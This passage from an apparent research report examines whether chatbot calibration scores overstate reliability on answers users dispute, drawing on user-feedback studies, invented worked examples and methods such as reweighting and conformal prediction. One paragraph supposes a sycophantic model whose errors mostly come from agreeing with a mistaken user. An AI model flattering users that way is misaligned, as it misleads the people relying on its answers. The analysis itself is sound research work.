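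| Judge of correctness | Dispute rate, familiar | Dispute rate, rare | Rare share of disputes if 10% of questions are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 19.8% | 22.0% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.1% | 21.5% | 14% |

Under these assumptions, disputes are barely more concentrated on rare questions even when accuracy on them is far lower. They would be strongly concentrated there only if users were much better at spotting mistakes about rare or recent subjects than mistakes in general. Users may be that much better when the subject is their own work or the week's news, but Huang's data can't show whether they are.

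The calculation also applies Huang's data on disagreements about users' views to answers to factual questions, which Huang didn't study. The judge often called a challenge wrong because an objection or refusal was unwarranted, rather than because the assistant had a fact wrong. The assistant's stance also wasn't randomly assigned, so the conversations with challenges may have differed from those with endorsements in other ways, such as their topics.

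The 20.5% figure is probably too high for disagreements in general. Huang drew the challenges from the top 0.6% of replies in an automated ranking, which favoured clear, explicit ones. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users pushed back on only 8% to 10%. The main figures also leave out users who didn't reply. Counting them as not pushing back, in a smaller sample of 300, gave rates of 14.0% after challenges and 6.7% after endorsements.

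The model that labelled the users' messages may have missed many disputes, because it found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public dataset. The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, and people may treat newer assistants differently. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports large spikes of automated-looking traffic in WildChat after September 2024, so some of the later messages may not come from ordinary users.

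Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Huang's main simulator, a GPT-6 model playing the user, pushed back on 27.1% of replies whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the view the simulator was supposed to hold. After challenges, it pushed back 21% of the time when the assistant was right and 49% when the assistant was wrong. A test with this simulator would greatly exaggerate how closely disputes follow errors, so it could make disputes seem concentrated on rare questions when real users' disputes aren't.

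### What do users object to?

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) is the largest study of how users question chatbots' answers. It draws on WildChat and on ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with several chatbots. A language model labelled 368,644 exchanges in which the user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them. Not all of these were disputes, because checking includes neutral requests such as "What is your source?"

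Biswas and Lin also looked at conversations with at least five such exchanges. In the 10% where users checked or challenged answers most often, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

| Opening topic | Share of conversations in the most questioned tenth |
|---|---|
| Technical help | 14.0% |
| Seeking information | 12.4% |
| Writing | 5.2% |

Technical help likely ranks highest partly because users can test the answer. Even someone who couldn't have written the code can see that it doesn't run. Ease of checking is separate from familiarity, though users can more easily discover a bug in a very common type of program than a wrong birthplace for an obscure musician. The topic labels can't distinguish familiar questions from rare ones, and they describe only the first message of each conversation.

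More accurate models don't necessarily get fewer objections. In WildChat, users checked or challenged 20.1% of answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% from a later version of GPT-4o. These are raw rates for different users and tasks, so they don't show that the newer model caused more disputes. People may have asked it harder questions or expected more from it.

Users also object to refusals. After adjusting for other differences, Biswas and Lin found that a refusal raised the chance of a challenge by 17 percentage points in conversations that began with a request for information. But refusals made up only 0.6% of the exchanges, so they can't account for many disputes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that refusals were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere. However, their samples contained 1,000 replies each, and fewer than 1%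 of the WildChat replies were refusals, so the study could easily have missed a doubling of the refusal rate before negative feedback.

Much user feedback isn't about facts. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. They removed the non-English and offensive conversations, and the remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback.

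| Feedback | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | 24 |
| Tells the model it was wrong and gives a correction | 18 |
| Praises the model | 9 |
| Tells the model it was wrong without a correction | 13 |

Fewer than a third of these told the model it was wrong. Some of those may have been complaints that the model misunderstood the request, because the researchers' example of a correction begins "No, I wanted".

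*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a later study from the same group, asked a model whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model answered yes in 47.9% of cases, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts. The cases where it answered no were matters of preference, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan.

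Other objections may come from wrong expectations about the assistant. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found that 450 of 754 programming conversations contained a possible misconception about what the assistant could do. The researchers had used a language model to select conversations likely to contain one, so misconceptions are probably less common in programming conversations overall.

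If objections that aren't about facts are equally common on all subjects, they reduce the ratio between the overall dispute rates for rare and familiar questions. Suppose users dispute the facts in 5% of answers to familiar questions and 20% of answers to rare ones, and object for other reasons to another 10% of each. Factual disputes are then four times as common on rare questions, but the overall dispute rate is only twice as high, at 30% compared with 15%. A model estimating how reliable its answer is should therefore consider what kind of objection the user is making.

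### How often do people ask about rare or recent subjects?

Many conversations with chatbots don't involve factual questions. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding by Chatterji and colleagues that about one in four ChatGPT queries seeks information. Factual questions were more common on the WhatsApp chatbot, where over 90% of queries sought information and 58% of those required factual knowledge. Health was the largest topic, at 28% of queries. But Eltigani and colleagues warn that their users aren't representative, and 6% of users in the sample sent 80% of the queries.

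The best evidence on rare subjects comes from *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which used 7,917 names of people, places, products and organisations from WildChat, such as Nigeria and Jeyam Driving School. For 52% of the names, a web search returned no Wikipedia page. Models made more errors describing these subjects than describing those with a page.

This doesn't mean half of users' questions are about obscure subjects, because the dataset counts each name once. If users ask about ten famous people 100 times each and ten obscure people once each, the obscure people make up half the names but only 1% of the questions. Zhao and colleagues also removed names for which they found no usable web pages, so the dataset leaves out some of the rarest subjects.

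There is even less evidence on recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites an October 2025 Pew Research Center report which, going by its title, found that relatively few Americans get news from AI chatbots. But post-cutoff questions also include those about the latest version of a programming library or the current price of a train ticket. No published estimate seems to cover all of these, so the share $s$ in the earlier formula is unknown for post-cutoff questions, as it is for rare ones.

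### A study that could answer the question

To test the hypothesis, researchers would need a random sample of factual answers from current chatbots, including answers to which the user never replied. They would have to filter out automated traffic. They should also take only one answer from each conversation and limit the number from each user, because disputes cluster and a few argumentative conversations could otherwise dominate the results. Biswas and Lin found that users challenged 35% of answers that came immediately after a challenge, compared with 10% of those that came after the user accepted an answer.

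The researchers should classify each question as familiar, rare or post-cutoff before they see the user's reply. Wikipedia page views would help measure popularity but would miss subjects without a page. Zhao and colleagues used perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a name a lower probability. This works for unusual names, but not for an obscure person called John Smith. Counting how often the name appears with the person's occupation or town in a large collection of web text would be more reliable.

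A popularity score also can't cover every rare topic. Badhe and colleagues count little-documented languages, local customs and specialised procedures as rare, but questions about these may not involve a named person or thing to score. Human reviewers would have to classify those questions.

For post-cutoff questions, the researchers should compare the date when the answer was settled with the model's measured cutoff. They should put questions from the months when the model's knowledge tapers off in a separate group. They should also record whether the chatbot searched the web, since a search can turn a question the model couldn't answer into an easy one.

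Human reviewers, rather than models, should identify the disputes. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. The reviewers should also record what each dispute is about. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) divides challenges into six types, which could serve as a starting point. For example, "That's completely false" disputes a fact, while "You're not qualified to advise on this" disputes the model's right to give advice.

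Fact-checkers would then decide whether each answer was right, without knowing whether the user had disputed it. Model judges are risky because they do worse on problems they can't solve themselves. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a model compared two attempts to fix a faulty answer, only one of which had succeeded. It chose the successful one 88% of the time when it could fix the fault without help, but 72% of the time when it needed a user's feedback. A model judge would probably make more mistakes on rare facts than on familiar ones, which would distort the study's comparison of the two.

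The number of answers needed depends on the size of the difference. To compare dispute rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers. Here $z_1 = 2.24$ keeps the chance of a false positive at 5% across two comparisons, rare with familiar and post-cutoff with familiar. Setting $z_2 = 0.84$ gives each comparison an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

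| Dispute rate, familiar | Dispute rate, unfamiliar | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 4,600 |
| 10% | 15% | 830 |
| 10% | 20% | 240 |

A sample of 1,000 answers in each group would therefore detect a moderate concentration, but not the small one that errors alone might produce. Post-cutoff questions would take much longer to collect than familiar ones. If they made up 5% of factual questions, the researchers would need to screen about 20,000 to find 1,000.

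These samples would include only 100 to 150 disputed answers per group, enough to estimate their accuracy to within about 8 to 10 percentage points. Estimating it to within 5 points would take about 400 per group, so the researchers should collect more disputed answers. The fact-checkers would then have just under 4,000 answers to assess.

The researchers could match each disputed answer with an undisputed one from the same model, on a similar topic and at a similar point in the conversation. They should also match on whether the assistant had contradicted a view the user had stated, because this had a large effect in WildChat. The matched pairs would show whether disputed answers are wrong more often than similar undisputed ones. The dispute rates must still come from the random sample, because a matched set contains equal numbers of disputed and undisputed answers.

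Researchers can't tell from logs alone why a user stayed silent. They could give some users a short survey on whether they already knew something about the subject and whether they believed the answer. This would test the main argument for the hypothesis, that people spot errors about their own work, their town and the week's news. It would also show how many of those surveyed thought an answer was wrong but left without replying.

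## How far can an ordinary calibration score overstate reliability on disputed answers?

No published study reports how well calibrated models are on disputed answers, so we have to estimate the overstatement. In the invented example below, a model's confidence is only 1 point too high across all its answers but 8 points too high on the ones users dispute, because users more often dispute its answers to rare and post-cutoff questions. Its overconfidence on disputed answers rises to 18 points if users are also twice as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one.

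### What developers publish

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues checked the reports for more than two dozen major models released since GPT-4, from ten developers, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. The newest models they checked were GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Two reports from September 2026 also test factual accuracy without measuring confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 grades answers to AA-Omniscience as correct, incorrect or abstentions. Mythos 5.1 had a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of 0.57. Neither this score nor the guessing rate from the same test takes confidence into account.

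OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes something closer to a test on disputed answers. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measured how often newer models made any error in those conversations, and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test doesn't show how confident Astra was when it was wrong. It also uses answers that users of earlier models disputed, and Astra's users may dispute different ones.

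Most calibration figures therefore come from research benchmarks. Hu and colleagues mention two steps towards routine reporting: HELM (a broad suite of tests for language models) and the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this table are invented.

| | Familiar | Rare | Post-cutoff | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 85% | 12% | 3% | 100% |
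| Confidence | 90% | 80% | 75% | 88% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 65% | 40% | 87% |
| Overconfidence gap | −2 points | 15 points | 35 points | 1 point |
| Dispute rate | 4% | 10% | 30% | 5.5% |
| Share of disputes | 62% | 22% | 16% | 100% |

The model looks well calibrated overall because slight underconfidence on the many familiar questions nearly cancels large overconfidence on the others. The last row gives each kind's share of disputed answers, which is its share of questions times its dispute rate, divided by the overall dispute rate of 5.5%. Weighting by these shares instead of the shares of questions gives an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 78% on disputed answers. The gap is then 8 points.

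Expected calibration error (ECE) is also higher for disputed answers, but its value depends on how the answers are binned. If each kind of question has its own bin, ECE is 0.046 for all answers and 0.102 for disputed ones. If all the answers share one wide bin, the figures are 0.012 and 0.078.

Post-cutoff questions account for about 70% of the increase, although a random sample of 1,000 questions would include only about 30 of them. Each kind of question contributes its overconfidence gap multiplied by the change in its share. Post-cutoff questions make up 3% of all questions but 16% of disputes, which adds 4.7 points. Rare questions add 1.5 points, and the smaller share of familiar questions adds 0.5.

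### When users pick out wrong answers

The example so far assumes that users dispute right and wrong answers of the same kind equally often. Suppose instead that they are $k$ times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one. If a share $a$ of all answers of some kind are right, the share of disputed answers that are right is

$$\frac{a}{a + k(1-a)}.$$

With $k = 2$, accuracy on disputed answers is 85% for familiar questions, 48% for rare ones and 25% for post-cutoff ones. If each kind of question keeps the same share of disputes, overall accuracy on disputed answers is 67%. Average confidence is still 85%, so it overstates accuracy by 18 points.

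This assumes the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers to the same kind of question. If it were 10 points less confident in its wrong answers, its average confidence on disputed answers would fall to 84% and the gap would be 17 points.

The mix of questions and the selection of wrong answers can each widen the gap alone. The table shows the gap on disputed answers.

| | Right and wrong answers disputed equally often | Wrong answers disputed twice as often |
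|---|---|---|
| Same dispute rate for every kind | 1 point | 9 points |
| Dispute rates of 4%, 10% and 30% | 8 points | 18 points |

Selection adds 8 points when dispute rates are equal and 10 when they are unequal. The effect is larger with unequal rates because more of the disputes are about questions the model often gets wrong.

The two effects need different remedies. A model calibrated on each kind of question would have no mix effect, but selection would still reduce its accuracy on disputed answers. If it is 90% confident, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. With $k = 2$, an objection halves those odds to 4.5 to 1, an 82% chance of being right. The 90% was correct when the model computed it, before the user's objection added new evidence.

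The strength of that evidence depends on the user. In the earlier example, users who knew an obscure subject disputed 3% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so $k$ was about 23. An objection from such a user would reduce a calibrated probability of 90% to 28%.

### How much the inputs matter

Each row below changes one part of the original example. The figures are overconfidence gaps in percentage points, and the last column again assumes users dispute wrong answers twice as often as right ones.

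| Change | All answers | Disputed, mix only | Disputed, mix and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Users dispute 15% of post-cutoff answers, not 30% | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 6% of questions are post-cutoff, not 3% | 2 | 12 | 23 |
| No questions are post-cutoff | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Confidence on post-cutoff questions is 45%, not 75% | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Users dispute only 2% of rare and post-cutoff answers | 1 | 0 | 7 |

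Changes to the post-cutoff figures barely affect the overall gap but greatly change the gap on disputed answers. An improvement such as teaching the model to recognise post-cutoff questions could therefore matter a great deal in disputes but would barely change an ordinary calibration score.

The mix effect disappears if the model is equally overconfident on every kind of question, or if users dispute every kind equally often. The effect reverses if they mostly dispute familiar answers. In the last row, users seldom dispute answers about rare or recent subjects, perhaps because they don't know the correct ones. Without selection, the model is then very slightly underconfident on disputed answers.

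The selection effect reverses if users dispute right answers more often than wrong ones, which could happen with a model that tends to agree with its users. Suppose the model contradicts the user in 60% of its right answers but only 10% of its wrong ones, because most of its errors come from agreeing with a mistaken user. At the pushback rates Huang found on WildChat, users would dispute 14.5% of its right answers and 13.4% of its wrong ones, even though those rates were higher for wrong answers both when the assistant disagreed with the user and when it agreed.

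That ratio is only 0.92, though, which would lower the gap on disputed answers from 8 points to 7. The gap would fall to the overall figure of 1 point only if users disputed wrong answers about 0.6 times as often as right ones.

A calibration score can also be too pessimistic if it comes from a benchmark that is harder than the questions people dispute. In the original example, a test of only rare questions would show a 15-point gap, almost twice the 8-point gap that the mix of questions alone produces on disputed answers. For this reason, scores from SimpleQA or Humanity's Last Exam may understate a model's reliability in disputes.

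### Using measured figures

Researchers have measured some of these inputs, but not the ones that determine the mix.

| Input | Closest measurement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of rare and post-cutoff questions | None | Unknown |
| Dispute rate for each kind | None | Unknown |
| How much more often users dispute wrong answers | 1.2 to 1.9 times, from Huang | Concerns users' stated views, not factual questions |
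| Confidence and accuracy on rare facts | 80% and 27%, for Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions | One small model |
| Confidence and accuracy after the cutoff | 80% and 65%, for GPT-5.2 on KalshiBench | Only yes-or-no forecasts |

The range of 1.2 to 1.9 comes from dividing the pushback rate for wrong positions by the rate for right ones. The ratio was 1.2 after challenges, 1.7 after endorsements, and 1.9 after challenges when Claude Opus 5.5 judged which positions were correct. Using 1.2 to 1.9 instead of 2 in the original example gives a gap of 11 to 18 points on disputed answers. The true ratio could be outside this range, since the evidence for the lowest figure is also consistent with no difference between the two rates.

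We can redo the example with the accuracy and confidence that Xi and colleagues reported for Qwen3-14B, with TriviaQA standing in for familiar questions and EntityQuestions, which includes many obscure subjects, for rare ones. Suppose 88% of questions are familiar, 12% are rare and none are post-cutoff. The dispute rates are still 4% for familiar questions and 10% for rare ones.

The model's stated confidence is then 22 points too high over all answers. On disputed answers, it is 27 points too high because of the mix, and 31 to 40 points too high after applying Huang's ratios. An ordinary calibration score would already show clearly that this model is overconfident, but it would understate how overconfident the model is on disputed answers.

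Xi and colleagues trained a probe with an ECE of about 0.015 on both question sets, so the mix effect almost disappears if a developer uses the probe instead of stated confidence. Selection would still add 4 to 14 points if the probe gave the same estimate for right and wrong answers within each set. The true figure would be smaller, because a useful probe gives lower estimates for wrong answers.

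### Reweighting the test set

A developer can estimate the mix effect from an ordinary test set by weighting each answer according to its kind of question. The weight is the rate at which users dispute answers to that kind of question, divided by the overall dispute rate. In the example, the weights are 0.73 for familiar questions, 1.82 for rare ones and 5.45 for post-cutoff ones. The developer needs graded test answers sorted by kind of question, and dispute rates from real conversations.

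Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few answers count for a lot. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. In the example, 1,000 weighted answers are worth about 575 unweighted ones.

*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind this kind of weighting, and disputes can violate both. The relationship between a question and its outcome must be the same in the test set and in use, and every kind of question that occurs in use must also be possible in the test set.

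Reweighting only by the kind of question assumes that disputed answers of each kind are right as often as answers of that kind in general. A disputed answer about a rare fact is less likely to be right than rare answers in general, so this reweighting would give a gap of 8 points when the true gap was 18. Weights based on each question's dispute rate could capture some of the difference, but most questions don't come up often enough to estimate that rate.

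The developer could also give wrong answers more weight than right ones. But finding the correct weights requires fact-checking a sample of disputed answers, which would directly show how accurate those answers are.

A test set with no post-cutoff questions violates the other assumption, because there are no such answers to reweight. If the developer left out post-cutoff questions and reweighted the rest, the gap in the example would look like 2 points instead of 8.

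The developer could honestly report only a range for the gap on disputed answers. The model's average confidence on post-cutoff questions can be calculated from its answers without grading them, but its accuracy on them could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Since these questions make up 16% of disputes, the gap could be anywhere from −2 to 14 points, before accounting for selection. A larger test set of older questions wouldn't narrow this range.

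Developers also need to write new post-cutoff questions for each new model, because its training data may include the answers to the old ones.

### Recalibrating each kind of question

Reweighting only improves the estimate of the model's reliability. A developer can also correct the model's confidence separately for each kind of question. In the example, the correction would change confidence from 90% to 92% for familiar questions, from 80% to 65% for rare ones and from 75% to 40% for post-cutoff ones. Average confidence would then match accuracy for any mix of the three, so the developer wouldn't need to know the dispute rates.

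Correction can change which answers a model defends. If the rule is to defend every answer above 70% confidence, the uncorrected model would defend its answers to all three kinds of question, while the corrected model would defend only its answers to familiar ones.

The developer needs graded answers of each kind, though perhaps not many. Zollo and colleagues ran a version of their method with 400 graded questions from each dataset. Average ECE on factual and science questions was 0.064, compared with 0.293 for raw token probabilities. But they tested it on other questions from the same datasets, and real questions about rare facts vary more.

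Graded answers may not exist yet for very recent events. The main version of Zollo and colleagues' method uses agreement between samples instead, but they acknowledge that it can fail when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. This is likely to happen with questions about office-holders who have since been replaced.

The system must also recognise which kind of question a user is asking. Suppose it mistakes half the post-cutoff questions for familiar ones, both when the developer fits the correction and when people use the model. It would then give those questions about 91% confidence, even though its accuracy on them was 40%. The gap on disputed answers would shrink from 8 points to 4, but confidence in the misclassified answers would be further from their accuracy than before the correction.

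The selection effect remains even if the system identifies every question correctly. With $k = 2$, the recalibrated model would be 10 points overconfident on disputed answers. Dividing the odds that an answer is correct by $k$ after an objection would remove this gap, but requires estimating $k$ for each kind of question.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that should include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 85%. The developer starts with calibration questions whose answers are known and gives each right answer a score that rises as the model's confidence in it falls, such as 1 minus that confidence. The developer then finds a cutoff with at least 85% of the scores at or below it. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

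The 85% holds only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions. Suppose the model in the example gives the right answer 5% confidence whenever it is wrong. Then the right answers to 86% of all questions have scores of 0.2 or less, so the cutoff is 0.2. Even without selection, that cutoff would include the right answer for only 71% of disputed questions.

Tibshirani and colleagues addressed this problem in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) by weighting the calibration scores. For a new question $x$, calibration question $x_i$ gets the weight

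$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_j w(x_j)},$$

where $w$ is the question's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the calibration set. The cutoff is the lowest score at which the weights add up to 85%. The new question's own weight counts as an infinitely high score, because its right answer is unknown.

In the example, the cutoff rises to 0.95, so the set includes every answer that the model gives at least 5% confidence. The user's alternative would often be among them. A chatbot could then present several possible answers instead of defending one, although long lists would be little use.

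A small calibration set can make the method useless. With 100 calibration questions in the example's proportions, a new post-cutoff question has 5.2% of the total weight, which leaves 94.8% for the calibration questions. That is too little to reach a 95% target, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer. The same happens at any target if the calibration set has no post-cutoff questions, because the new question's weight is then effectively infinite.

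Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers disputed questions only as a group, so the sets could contain the right answer more than 85% of the time for familiar questions and much less often for post-cutoff ones. The guarantee also doesn't account for selection if the weights depend only on the kind of question.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Podkopaev and Ramdas studied a weighted version of conformal prediction for label shift, where outcomes become more or less common but the cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Selection within a kind fits this description if the outcome is whether the model's answer was right. Correcting for it would still require estimating how many disputed answers are wrong.

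### Adjusting from feedback

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a way to avoid estimating weights in 2021. Their method adjusts a conformal system after each result:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate the system uses for question $t$, and $\gamma$ is the step size. $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points, which tends to make the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 percentage points. The adjustments balance when one set in ten misses.

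This works however the questions change, including when users start asking about events after the cutoff. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, and it can take many questions to become useful. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the average error rate after $T$ questions is within about $181/T$ of the target, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1.8 after 10,000. The system could also meet its target overall while being too cautious on familiar questions and too confident on recent ones.

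The method requires knowing whether each set included the right answer. A coding assistant can sometimes check by running the program, and a forecasting system can check once the event is over. An ordinary chatbot usually receives only the objection. If it counted every objection as an error, it would become more cautious after every dispute, even though about two-thirds of the disputed answers in the example were right.
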